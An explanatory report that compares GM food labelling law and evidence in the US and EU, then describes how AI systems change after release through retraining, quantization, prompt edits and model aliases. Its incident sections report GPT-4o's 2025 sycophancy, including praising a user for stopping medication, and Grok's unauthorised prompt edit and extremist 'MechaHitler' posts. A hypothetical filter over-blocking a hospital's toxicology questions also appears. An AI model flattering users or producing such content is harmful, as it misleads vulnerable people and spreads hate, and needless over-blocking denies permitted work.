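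The trial court rejected the challenge to the treatment of refined foods, but on 31 October 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that part of the decision. Judge Collins, writing for all three judges, began with the ordinary meaning of "contain", which is to have something within. Collins thought it was clear, "without having to resort to epistemological philosophizing", that whether a food has modified DNA within it differs from whether a particular test can find it.

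USDA had a reasonable reply. Courts rarely require certainty, and if a proper test finds no modified DNA, a court might fairly conclude that there probably isn't any. Collins answered that USDA had acknowledged in its own rule that a test might not be sensitive enough, without specifying how sensitive it had to be. USDA had also stated that a more accurate test in future could bring an exempt food within the standard, which would make little sense if the first test had shown that the food contained no modified DNA.

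The validated refining process was even weaker evidence. Once a refinery had passed, the rule required new tests only if the process changed, so the refinery could apparently keep relying on the old result even if scientists invented a better test. USDA's lawyers said that companies would generally have to use improved methods, but could not point to any words in the rule that required it. A trigger that depends only on changes to the product or process will miss cases like this, where the food is the same but people have learned something new about it.

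The court did not find that beet sugar contains modified DNA, and it rejected the challengers' claim that every refined food from a GM crop must carry a disclosure. The 2016 law also requires the Secretary to determine "the amounts of a bioengineered substance" that make a food bioengineered. Collins read this as a power to exclude foods that contain too little, and said USDA could even set the amount at a test's limit of detection. But the court could not uphold the 2018 rule on that ground, because USDA had not relied on this power when it excluded undetectable material, and judges may uphold an agency's use of discretion only for the reasons the agency gave at the time.

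USDA could therefore exempt the same sugar again, but it would have to say that the sugar may contain a little modified DNA and that the amount is too small to matter. It could no longer treat a failure to detect any as proof that there is none. The exemption would then be a visible policy choice that people could dispute, rather than what looked like a scientific finding. USDA would also have to explain why it now tolerated a small amount in food deliberately made from GM crops, having refused to do so in 2018. The court saw nothing in the law to prevent USDA from tolerating it.

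The challengers also lost their argument that companies should be able to comply by using more familiar terms, such as "genetically engineered" or "GMO". The court accepted USDA's view that those terms might cover more techniques than the law does, and that a single term would be less confusing than a choice of several. Companies must use "bioengineered", though they may add the familiar terms.

### QR codes and text messages

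The 2016 law let manufacturers choose between words, a symbol and a digital link, such as a QR code. Congress had doubts about the link and ordered a study of whether shoppers could use it. If they could not, USDA had to provide "additional and comparable options". The consultancy Deloitte did the study, which led the Secretary to conclude that digital links would not give shoppers sufficient access to the disclosure under ordinary shopping conditions.

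USDA kept the QR code anyway, saying the law required it to offer a digital link. It then added a fourth choice, a label inviting shoppers to text for information. Companies could still use a QR code without the text-message option, so shoppers who couldn't scan the code were not much better off, although a telephone number had to appear beside it. In 2022 the trial court held that both provisions were unlawful. It said USDA should have fixed the digital option, for instance by adding text-message instructions to it, and had no power to create a separate fourth choice.

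The trial court nonetheless left both provisions in force while USDA reconsidered them, because it feared disruption to the food industry. The concern had some basis, since tens of thousands of products already carried digital links by 2018. But the appeals court thought a delayed end date would address it, and ordered the trial court to set one. After that date, neither method in its present form will satisfy the duty, though USDA may still write a better digital option.

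### Where the American rule stands in late 2026

On 3 August 2026 the trial court set the date at 1 January 2028 for the two digital provisions and the exclusion of undetectable material. The government had asked to keep the digital provisions until 2029, but the court refused, according to *Court Sets January 1, 2028 Deadline* (Begley and Schultz, 2026), a bulletin from the law firm Wiley. Until then the 2018 rule remains in force, and a sweet maker can keep using beet sugar without a disclosure.

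USDA planned to replace the provisions in two steps. An earlier Wiley bulletin, *USDA Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rulemaking Timeline Takes Shape* (2026), describes the timetable the government gave the court. USDA would propose a new definition in the summer of 2026 and finalize it by the end of the year. It would propose new rules on digital disclosure by spring 2027 and finalize them that autumn, after another study of whether shoppers can use digital disclosures. When Begley and Schultz wrote on 24 August, the first proposal was still at the planning stage. In its brief, the government called its mistake about refined foods "minor" and argued that USDA could adopt the same rule again.

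Some forecasts for 2028 don't allow for that possibility. The trade journalist Inklebarger (2026) headlined an article *Roughly 80% of US food products will be labeled GMO by 2028*. That is about the share of foods thought to contain GM ingredients in 2016, so Inklebarger seems to assume that nearly all of them will need a disclosure. Zimmerman (2026) was right to use "could" in the title *More ultraprocessed foods could carry GMO labels after court ruling*, because most refined sugar and oil may stay unlabelled if USDA sets its threshold at the limit of detection.

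If USDA sets no threshold in time, companies will have to apply the law as written. A sugar refinery would have to decide whether its product contains any modified DNA, though no test can rule that out completely. Many companies would probably print the disclosure to be safe.

### The European Union's numbers

The EU avoids the American dispute over refined foods by covering food "produced from" a GM organism as well as food that contains one. Under its 2003 regulation on GM food and feed, sugar from GM beet needs a label whether or not it contains detectable modified DNA. Inspectors cannot tell by testing the sugar whether it came from GM beet, so the system depends on records tracing the crop from one business to the next.

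The EU also exempts GM material that is accidental or technically unavoidable, but only up to 0.9 percent of an ingredient, a much lower limit than in the US. Tortilla chips made from conventional corn with 2 percent stray GM corn would therefore need a label in the EU but not in the US.

In June 2026 the EU adopted separate rules for plants altered by newer techniques such as gene editing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* (2026) entered into force on 16 July, but Brunton (2026), in *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants*, notes that all but three of its articles apply only after a two-year implementation period. Gene-edited crops will therefore remain under the older rules until mid-2028. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the EU is moving to regulate these plants by their final genetic make-up rather than by how breeders made them.

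The regulation divides the plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants with "a limited number and type of changes" that conventional breeding could also have produced, according to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). Once officials verify that a plant meets the criteria, the law treats it like a conventional one, so food made from it needs no GM label. Plants with more extensive or complex changes go into category 2 and must still be authorised, traceable and labelled (ERA Portal Austria, 2026).

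This is the same idea as the second half of the American definition, which also depends on whether breeding could have achieved the change. The Americans left the idea undefined, whereas the EU tried to define it by counting changes. In the European Commission's original proposal of 2023, a category 1 plant could differ from its parent by no more than 20 modifications. Each insertion or substitution could involve at most 20 nucleotides, the letters of DNA, but a deletion could be of any length. In 2024 the Parliament voted instead for a limit of three small changes in any stretch of DNA that codes for a protein. A plant with ten small edits to one gene could therefore qualify under the Commission's proposal but not under the Parliament's.

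With a numerical limit, a breeder can sequence the plant, count the changes and know before spending much money which rules apply, and a regulator can repeat the count. But the number of changes is a poor guide to their effect, because one deletion can disable a gene and alter the whole plant, while twenty substitutions elsewhere may do nothing noticeable. The limit is therefore better understood as a rough test of whether breeding could have produced the plant than as a measure of how much the food has changed.

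AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) reports that campaign groups critical of the regulation expect it to make GM-derived products hard to avoid and to create contamination risks for organic producers. Luigi Tozzi of Safe Food Advocacy Europe called category 1 plants "invisible and undetectable". Without a label or a usable test, a shopper who objects to the editing itself has to rely on what suppliers choose to disclose.

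At the Parliament's request, the EU also excluded from category 1 any plant engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticidal substances, however few changes it has. A maize plant with a single edit that let it survive weedkiller would not qualify, though one edited to survive drought might. Clearfield crops, which gained a similar tolerance through older methods, still need no GM label.

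## What did GM labels change for shoppers and food companies?

Most of the evidence on American GM labels comes from Vermont, whose law was in force only in July 2016, before the federal law overrode it.

The effects of Vermont's law were hard to isolate because labelling was uneven. Thomas, Fan and Stevens (2020), in *Consumer Purchasing Response to Genetically Engineered Labeling*, explain that shops had six months to sell old stock without labels, and that many manufacturers hesitated because they expected Congress to intervene. Other manufacturers, including Campbell's and General Mills, had announced labels for the whole country. Nobody knows exactly which packets in Vermont carried a GM label that July, and some packets elsewhere may have carried one too. Most researchers therefore used difference-in-differences. They measured the change in Vermont when the labels arrived, then subtracted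 the change somewhere else over the same months.

### Did shoppers take the label as a warning?

Food companies feared that GM labels would make shoppers think the food was unsafe. Governments often require labels to disclose dangers, such as allergens, so a shopper might reasonably assume that a compulsory GM label also warns of one. In a 2018 Pew survey that Thomas and colleagues cite, 49 percent of Americans already believed that GM ingredients were worse for health, although a National Academies review of more than 900 studies had found no substantiated evidence of risk. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose 2017 essay they also cite, questioned whether a label could be worth its cost if people wanted it because they misunderstood the science. Other researchers predicted that labels would reduce concern, because people tend to worry less about a risk when they feel they can control it.

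Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, tested these predictions with 7,871 survey responses. Vermonters told telephone interviewers how strongly they supported or opposed GM food. People in other states rated online how concerned they were that GM food was a health hazard. Both scales ran from 1 to 5, with higher numbers meaning more opposition or concern.

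| Survey date | Vermont, average opposition | Other states, average concern |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 |
| November 2016, after labels | 3.47 | 3.36 |
| March 2017, after labels | 3.72 | 3.19 |

Kolodinsky and Lusk concluded that the labels reduced opposition by 19 percent. That figure is probably too high. The simplest comparison gives a relative fall of 0.28 points, or about 7 percent. The 19 percent is based on a larger estimate, 0.59 points, from a model that gives each place its own trend. Opposition in Vermont had been rising before the labels, so the model in effect extends that rise and measures the fall from the projected level. Kolodinsky and Lusk then divided the 0.59 by the level of opposition after the labels. Dividing by the projected level without labels would give 16 percent.

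The table also shows that by March 2017 opposition in Vermont was nearly back to its level three years earlier, so much of the fall was from an unusual peak in March 2016. Using two different questions also weakens the comparison. Subtracting one change from the other removes any constant gap between the questions, but people's general opposition to GM food and their worry about their own next few meals could respond differently to the same news.

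The survey is good evidence against a large warning effect, since every version of the model estimates an effect in the opposite direction. It is weaker evidence that labels make people more accepting of GM foods. In a Purdue University article by Wallheimer, Lusk suggested that labels might do this because shoppers saw the words on brands they already trusted and decided that the ingredients must be all right.

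Another survey of Vermonters, which Thomas and colleagues summarise, suggests that the label could not have changed opinion much in either direction. Only about a third of respondents remembered seeing it, and roughly half of those used it to act on views they already held. Just 4 percent of all respondents said the label itself had affected their preferences and purchases.

### What happened to sales

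Thomas and colleagues studied Campbell's soup because, of all GM products, it was the one they could be most confident carried a label. They compared sales in Vermont with sales in Washington and Oregon, where voters had narrowly rejected GM labels. The final version of their study, *Consumer purchasing response to mandatory genetically engineered labeling* (2022), reports that sales of the labelled soup fell by 5.9 percent during the month the law was in force. Sales of products labelled non-GMO rose by 2.5 percent, and sales of organic products, which also exclude GM ingredients, rose by 1.7 percent. All three changes reversed after the repeal, and soup sales rose by 6 percent.

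The labels themselves do not easily explain the reversal. Campbell's had announced that it would label its products nationwide, and Kolodinsky and Lusk note that labels stayed on packets in Vermont for months after the repeal. Shoppers may have reacted to the publicity in July, which included a rally on the statehouse steps, and then lost interest. The soup study's baseline also covered only about five weeks of earlier sales.

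For breakfast cereal, however, Adalja, Liaukonyte and colleagues found in *GMO and non-GMO labeling effects* that Vermont's compulsory label had no effect on demand. Their working paper, *Direct and Indirect Effects of Mandatory GMO Disclosure* (2021), examined cereals from Kellogg's, General Mills and Post, which together had over 87 percent of the national market. It compared Vermont with a weighted mix of Maine counties where earlier sales had followed a similar pattern. In the six months after the law took effect, the market share of GM cereals in Vermont did not change detectably, either on its own or relative to Maine.

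This finding has limits too. The margin of error includes a possible fall of about two percentage points in the GM cereals' share. The three companies also labelled their cereals nationally from about April 2016, so shoppers in Maine could see the same labels. The comparison with Maine therefore tests whether Vermonters, who had heard far more about GM food, responded more strongly to the label. It can't show what would happen if only one state had the label. Pazuniak (2018) compared breakfast foods in Vermont and Oregon and, according to Thomas and colleagues, also found no significant short-term change in sales, though it is unclear how many of the GM products had labels.

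Adalja and colleagues found that purchases changed before the labels appeared. After Vermont's House of Representatives passed the bill in May 2013, the share of non-GMO cereals rose by about 1.6 percentage points more in Vermont than in the Maine comparison. Campaigners told the researchers that they had held events across the state, and officials had sought public comment on the details of the rule. Nationally, 55 new non-GMO cereals sold better when and where more people searched Google for "GMO". Searches may partly reflect tastes that people already had, but the timing in Vermont suggests that the debate over the label affected more purchases than the label did. The debate may also help explain why opposition in Vermont was so high in March 2016, shortly before the law took effect.

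Earlier research had led companies to expect much larger losses. Adalja and colleagues cite reviews of surveys and laboratory experiments in which people were willing to pay, on average, over 40 percent more for the non-GMO version of a food. Such studies draw attention to a single attribute, whereas a shopper in a supermarket also sees prices, brands and many other claims. *GMO Food Labels Do Not Affect College Student Food Selection* similarly reports that students disliked GMOs, but the labels did not change what they chose.

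### Would sellers disclose without a law?

Vermonters who wanted to avoid GM cereal could already look for a non-GMO label, so a compulsory label may not have been needed. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, sellers will reveal the quality of their goods without being forced to.

Suppose four farms sell jars of honey that look alike, and a fully informed buyer would pay $4, $3, $2 and $1 for them. If no jar has a quality label, buyers pay the average, $2.50. The $4 farm can get its full price by having its honey tested and printing the result on the jar. Buyers then know that the remaining jars are worth $2 on average, so the $3 farm labels its honey too. That leaves an average of $1.50, so the $2 farm does the same. Only the $1 honey is still unlabelled, and buyers can infer from the missing label that it is the worst.

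The argument depends on cheap and trustworthy tests. If a test cost 60 cents a jar, the $2 farm wouldn't label its honey, because a label would gain it only 50 cents. Buyers also have to agree roughly on which honey is better and realise that farms know how good their own honey is. Most importantly, buyers have to notice when a label is missing and assume the worst about the honey.

People often fail at that last step. In a laboratory experiment that Jin, Luca and Martin published in 2021, one player saw a secret number and chose whether to reveal it to a second player, who then guessed it. The first players did better when the guess was high, and they tended to reveal high numbers and hide low ones. The second players did not lower their guesses enough when the number was hidden, unless they had repeatedly learned the true number after earlier rounds. Grocery shoppers get no such feedback,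 because they can't taste whether corn syrup came from a GM crop.

The non-GMO label tests the argument that shoppers assume the worst about foods without a label. The Non-GMO Project, a nonprofit, began verifying products in 2010 and allows no more than 0.9 percent GM material. Adalja and colleagues report that it had verified over 60,000 products, and that sales of products with a verified non-GMO label exceeded $26 billion in 2019. If the argument is right, the spread of this label should have reduced demand for foods without it.

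Yeh, Gómez and Kaiser (2019), in *Signaling impacts of GMO labeling on fruit and vegetable demand*, looked for this effect by asking more than 1,300 people to choose between strawberries, apples and potatoes with different labels. Labelling some of the produce "Not-GM" did not reduce demand for the unlabelled produce. This could mean people didn't care, or had already assumed the unlabelled produce was GM. But demand for the unlabelled produce rose when some of the produce carried a GM label, so people evidently did care and took the missing GM label as a good sign.

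That inference would often be wrong under the American standard, because it exempts refined ingredients and small manufacturers. A compulsory label with many exemptions can therefore mislead the people who rely on it most, while a non-GMO label means much the same whether or not other products are labelled.

Adalja and colleagues suggest that voluntary labels may already be an efficient way to disclose GM ingredients. They have a good case for committed avoiders, who only need to find a non-GMO label and don't have to interpret its absence. The case is weaker for shoppers who would care if told but never think to look. Voluntary labels also leave the cost with the people who want the information. Pazuniak found that non-GMO goods cost about five cents an ounce more, and the gap was similar in the cereal data, at roughly 30 cents against 25, though better ingredients and brand names may account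 for some of it. A compulsory label spreads the cost more widely. Alliance for Science (2022) reports estimated costs for the national standard of $569 million to $3.6 billion in the first year and $68 million to $391 million a year after that.

### The national label and the QR code

There is much less evidence on the national label. Linlin Fan, one of the researchers on the soup study, told Penn State in 2022 that the label's effects were a subject for future work, and nobody seems to have published a comparable study of sales since. Such a study would be difficult because the standard applies in every state, leaving no obvious place for comparison, and some companies adopted the wording years before they had to. Adalja and colleagues predicted in 2021 that the label would have little effect in the short run, because most companies had chosen small text and shoppers might not connect the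 word "bioengineered" with the "GMO" they had heard about.

The evidence is better on the QR code, which companies may still use instead of words until the court's deadline in 2028. Deloitte's research for the government, published as USDA's *Study of Electronic or Digital Link Disclosure* (2017), drew on more than 150 observations and in-depth conversations, and on online contributions from nearly 1,000 people. All the participants wanted to know whether food was bioengineered. When researchers watched people try to find out through a digital link, technical problems stopped nearly all of them.

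Some shoppers never tried to scan the code. In 40 in-depth conversations, nobody both recognised it and associated it with information about food. Of the people the researchers observed, 85 percent struggled with the scanning apps, regardless of how comfortable they were with technology. None of the 42 retailers the team visited had a scanner that customers could use to open the link. Yet 62 percent of the study's respondents had mentioned no difficulty that might stop them from using a digital link. A government that relied only on what people said would have underestimated the problem.

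Some of these problems have eased because most phone cameras now read QR codes without a separate app. But a disclosure that is legally available to everyone can still reach very few people, because they have to want the information enough to make the effort. UDaily's *To scan or not to scan* describes an experiment with 417 travellers at a ferry terminal in Delaware, who could buy oysters bred with an extra set of chromosomes. Of those offered a QR code, 1 percent used their own phone to learn more, compared with more than 50 percent when the researchers handed people a scanner. When offered a clickable web link, 20 percent used it.

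### How companies changed their recipes

A company can avoid a label by changing the product so that it no longer needs one. Vermont's law gave companies a strong reason to do this, with fines of up to $1,000 a day for each unlabelled product. Some stopped supplying the state instead. Thomas and colleagues cite press reports that Price Chopper, a large grocery chain in Vermont, expected to lose at least 3,000 products.

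The effect of GM labels is clearest in sugar. Refined sugar from beet and cane is chemically identical, but almost all American sugar beet is GM, and the sugar cane grown at the time was not. Carter and Schaefer (2018), in *Impacts of Mandatory GE Food Labeling*, found that the prices of beet and cane sugar never differed by more than two cents a pound between 2008 and 2015. In late 2015 and early 2016, Hershey, Kellogg's, General Mills and others announced that they would switch to cane, and several gave Vermont's law as the main reason. The gap then widened, and at one point cane sugar cost 7.9 cents a pound more than beet sugar.

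Carter and Schaefer used world sugar prices to estimate what American prices would have been without the law. They concluded that the law lowered the price of beet sugar by about 13 percent and raised the price of cane sugar by about 1 percent. Over twelve months, beet processors lost about $435 million in revenue and cane refiners gained about $40 million. Food companies that kept buying beet sugar paid less for it, which accounts for some of the beet processors' loss.

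The main rival explanation is the restrictions on Mexican sugar that began in December 2015. When Carter and Schaefer allowed for these, their estimates grew to a 16 percent fall in beet prices but jumped to a 13 percent rise in cane prices. The effect on beet is therefore much more certain than the effect on cane. The break in prices also came between May and July 2016, as the law was taking effect, and world prices showed no similar break.

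The price gap lasted at least until the end of 2017, well after Vermont's law had ended. Carter and Schaefer argue that a company that has advertised non-GMO ingredients cannot easily return to GM ones, because customers may see the change as a decline in quality and campaigners may attack it. Switching back would also save little, since sugar is a small part of the price of most processed foods. The law could therefore have a lasting effect on what companies bought, even though it was in force for only a month.

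European food companies had made similar choices earlier. Thomas and colleagues summarise a 2008 study by Gruère, Carter and Farzin that compared the EU's compulsory labels with Canada's voluntary system. In countries where people strongly distrusted genetic engineering, manufacturers replaced GM ingredients to avoid the label. A biscuit maker, for example, could use sunflower oil instead of soybean oil. Compulsory labels were meant to let shoppers choose between GM and non-GM food, but they left shoppers with less choice because companies stopped offering the GM version.

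Public distrust might have driven out GM ingredients even without a label, so the label was probably not the only cause. But companies removed GM crops from foods that would have needed a label and kept using them where none was required. European farmers, for example, continued to feed imported GM soya to their animals, whose meat, milk and eggs do not need a GM label under EU law. The American evidence fits this pattern. Vermont's label informed a minority of shoppers and had at most a small, brief effect on sales of labelled food, but the prospect of having to print it led large companies to change their ingredients nationwide.

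## What changes in an AI system after its release?

Unlike a crop variety, an AI system can keep changing after its release. Abraham and Bucknall sort the changes into three layers: the model itself, the system around it, and the surface, meaning the app or connection customers use to reach it.

### The weights

The most direct way to change a model is to train it further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains the model to imitate a broad set of ideal answers. It then gives the model prompts, scores the answers with several "reward signals", and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI also decides how much each signal counts, and changing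 that balance can alter the model's manner on every subject.

Further training rarely improves everything. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 test questions correctly before an update and 73 after it. It may have gained three correct answers, or gained twelve and lost nine. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared versions of two small open models, each with seven to eight billion weights, and found that performance improved on some questions and worsened on others. Performance changed reliably on 21 percent of test questions after a minor update to one model, and on 28 percent after the other moved to a new generation. The figures may differ for the largest models. A deployer whose customers ask the questions that the model now answers less well has a worse product, even though the model's overall score rose.

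Developers also change weights to save money. In distillation, they train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and usually sell the result under a new name. In quantization, they keep the model but store each weight less precisely. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 reduces the possible values of each weight from 65,536 to 16, so the developer has to round. A model with 100 billion weights shrinks from 200 gigabytes to about 50 and is cheaper to run. The rounding is not supposed to change the model's behaviour, but it can change some answers.

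Customers often can't find out how much a company has rounded a model's numbers. Abraham and Bucknall looked at seven companies that run other developers' models for a fee, and only Together AI disclosed the precision of each model. It runs OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format. Groq offers the same model but does not disclose its precision.

### The system around the model

A company can edit a system prompt in minutes because it does not have to retrain the model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* include a system prompt edit in May 2025 to make ChatGPT use its image generator when someone asks for a picture, and another in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational.

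A company can change an AI system's answers by routing conversations to a different model. In autumn 2025 OpenAI was sending conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models. On 3 October it announced that it would send those conversations to an updated GPT-5 Instant instead, if the user had selected automatic routing or a non-reasoning model. A person in distress could therefore get help from a different model than they had the week before, without choosing a new one.

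The company can also change how long a model works on a problem before it answers. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened this time for the two lower settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking because users seemed to prefer faster responses. It mistakenly shortened the time for the "Extended" setting too, which people choose when they want more careful work. OpenAI recorded both changes in its release notes on 4 February, when it corrected the mistake.

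Even a change to the code that prepares a user's input can affect how an AI system performs. OpenAI's *Changelog* for API customers records that on 25 September 2026 it fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna encoded images. The models had been on sale for three days. OpenAI advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations. This was sensible, because a fix can also disrupt a deployer's product. A company that had changed its software to work around the fault might have to reverse the change.

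Changes to search, tools and safety filters can alter what an AI system does without changing the underlying model. Adding a search function can let the system answer questions about events after the model's training ended, and a stricter filter can block an answer that the model still produces.

### Chatbots and programming interfaces

The same model name can refer to different products in an app and an API. In February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT but left it in the API. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon planned to keep it on its cloud service until 10 September.

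The model answering a user can also change during a single session. Since March 2026, paying ChatGPT users who reach their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking have received answers from the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. A test of the API therefore does not show what chatbot users will see, or vice versa.

### Aliases and snapshots

Deployers choose a model by putting its name in their code. Some names identify a snapshot, one fixed version of the model, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Others are aliases, which stay the same while the developer changes the version behind them. OpenAI's "chat-latest" is an alias for a current ChatGPT model. OpenAI introduced it on 28 May 2026 and moved it to a new snapshot on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October, so a deployer that used the name throughout ran four versions in under five months.

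OpenAI recommends other models for products in regular use, but some customers want the newest version, and an alias saves them from having to switch. It is not always clear from a name whether it is an alias or refers to a fixed snapshot. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, Anthropic has used names without dates for fixed snapshots, so a name without a date is not necessarily an alias. Some hosts also redirect requests for an old model to a newer one. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Groq has done this with Llama models.

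A snapshot gives deployers only limited protection from change. It fixes the model, but the company can still change the filters or other software around it. The company will also eventually retire the snapshot, and the deployer will have to move to another model. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that one application passed all its tests on GPT-4-32k, but only 98 percent on GPT-4.1 and 97.3 percent on GPT-4.5-preview, both newer OpenAI models. The newer models were more capable in general, so the scores probably fell because the application's instructions suited the old one.

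### How often systems change

The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, examined 143 changelog entries from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, dated from October 2023 to January 2025. It sorted the updates into eight types and compared each type with the sources of "systemic risk", or large-scale harm, in the EU's AI Act and its code of practice. Its paper, *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, reports that 61.1 percent of the updates could increase systemic risk, while only 4.8 percent focused on safety and security.

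The first figure, 61.1 percent, is better read as the share of updates that added or extended something than as the share that made a model more dangerous. An update could count as increasing risk if it added a feature, improved a capability or made the model available to more people. Most attempts to improve a product could meet that definition. The study's examples include web search in Mistral's chatbot and a Gemini app for iPhones. Search changes what a chatbot can do, but an iPhone app mainly changes how many people use it.

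The counting is also unclear, because neither percentage matches a whole number of entries out of 143 (87 entries would be 60.8 percent and 88 would be 61.5 percent). The researchers may have split some entries into several updates. More importantly, a changelog contains only what a company chose to announce. A developer might say little about a new safety filter to avoid helping people get around it, so the true share of safety updates could be higher than 4.8 percent.

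The study gives better evidence that small updates add up. On average, updated models scored 10.2 percent higher than their original releases on graduate-level questions and 32.3 percent higher on mathematical reasoning. A safety report written at launch could therefore describe a noticeably weaker model than the one people use a year later.

The best recent count of unannounced changes comes from outside monitoring. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, each a single model offered by one company. Over more than four months, they looked for lasting shifts in the probabilities for the first token, or piece of text, in each reply, and found 37 suspected changes at seven companies. They asked some of the companies about the earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and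 Nebius would not give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and which customers might expect to be stable. This is partly because most of the endpoints offered such models, but the counts for each company also imply that open-weight endpoints changed more often, roughly once a year each, compared with once every four years for closed models. The hosts were apparently changing how they ran the open-weight models, since the published weights had stayed the same.

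These rates are rough. The researchers ignored small shifts to avoid false alarms, and they could monitor only services that reveal probabilities. They could not tell whether a shift came from a new model or new hardware. They detected no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, so not every provider makes frequent unannounced changes.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began replacing the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, posted that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported that OpenAI shared no new benchmark scores and had not yet put the update in the API. In the release notes, OpenAI promised better use of memory, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to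 the way it responds".

The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later wrote that it had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The Future Society cites a CNN report that ChatGPT replied "I am so proud of you" to a user who said they had stopped taking their medication and begun a spiritual awakening.

By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In less than a week, ChatGPT users had received a new model, different instructions for that model, and then the old model again. The release notes list the new version and its withdrawal but not Sunday's edit.

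On 29 April, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a much fuller account on 2 May. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

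OpenAI had weak warning signs before release. Its standard tests generally looked good, and people in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI relied on the test and trial results and released it, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI also admitted that its release notes had said too little, and that it had not announced the update proactively, because it expected the effects to be subtle. Altman had posted about the update and there was a release note, but users could not have learned from the note that ChatGPT might praise them for stopping their medication. OpenAI did not know this either. If the law had required OpenAI to disclose significant changes but let it judge their significance before release, it would probably have published much the same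 note.

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in August 2024, it told users that it would like to explain exactly how the answers differed, but that measuring and describing such differences was still a research problem. After the 2025 incident, it promised to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

### Grok's instructions on X

xAI's chatbot Grok answers posts on the social network X when someone tags it. In May 2025 it started bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa under posts about unrelated subjects. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the company's explanation. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation, telling it to give a particular response on a political topic. The change had bypassed xAI's review process. xAI had also blamed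 an unauthorised edit for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

xAI published this explanation within two days, but did not name the person responsible, quote the edit or say how it got past review. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that anyone could comment on each change.

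In early July xAI changed Grok's published prompt. The new version included instructions to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*) and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). The New York Times put the same questions to Grok under successive prompts. By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half of them had moved to the right, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Its answers on social topics such as abortion still leaned left, so the instructions had a large effect but did not control every answer.

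According to xAI, a separate change caused the worst behaviour. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, the company updated code that ran before Grok received a post. The update accidentally added old instructions to the prompt. Grok then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched off Grok's replies on X at 3:13 p.m. the next day, about 16 hours after the update.

xAI published its findings late on Friday 11 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the three instructions that it blamed after a series of experiments. One told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct. The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. Under an extremist post, Grok could follow these instructions by writing something extreme itself.

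*Groks instructies*, which reproduces the full statement, adds that the underlying model had not changed and that xAI's other services were unaffected. xAI also described how it tests the model and its prompt together before a release, but did not explain why those tests did not prevent the accident.

The published prompt therefore did not include all of Grok's instructions. A reader who checked GitHub on 8 July could find the line about politically incorrect claims and reasonably blame it for the antisemitic posts, but xAI blamed instructions that the reader could not see. Both sets of instructions encouraged offensive posts, and outsiders could not run the old system again to separate their effects. xAI also could not have given advance notice of an accident it did not know about, so a duty to disclose a change like this can only start when the company discovers the problem.

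### Five test cases

Any trigger for disclosure has to deal with very different changes, all of which a company can make without giving its product a new name. Five cases cover most of the range:

1. A one-line system prompt edit. In July 2025 Grok 4 was searching for Elon Musk's views when users asked for its own opinion. As Willison (2025) recorded, xAI added a line telling it to rely on independent analysis, and published the edit. The weights stayed the same.
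2. A safety filter update. A developer makes its filter block more questions about poisons. Most people notice nothing, but a hospital's toxicology service stops getting some of the answers it needs.
3. Compressed weights. A host rounds a model's weights from 16 bits to 4 to cut its costs. Nearly every stored number changes, but the host intends the model to behave as before.
4. Fine-tuning on narrow data. A bank trains a model on a few thousand transcripts from its mortgage helpline. Training on one subject can also change answers on others, so the effects may reach well beyond mortgages.
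5. A new model behind an old name. A developer moves an alias to a successor model, as DeepSeek did with "deepseek-chat". Any part of the behaviour may change, while the deployer's code stays the same.

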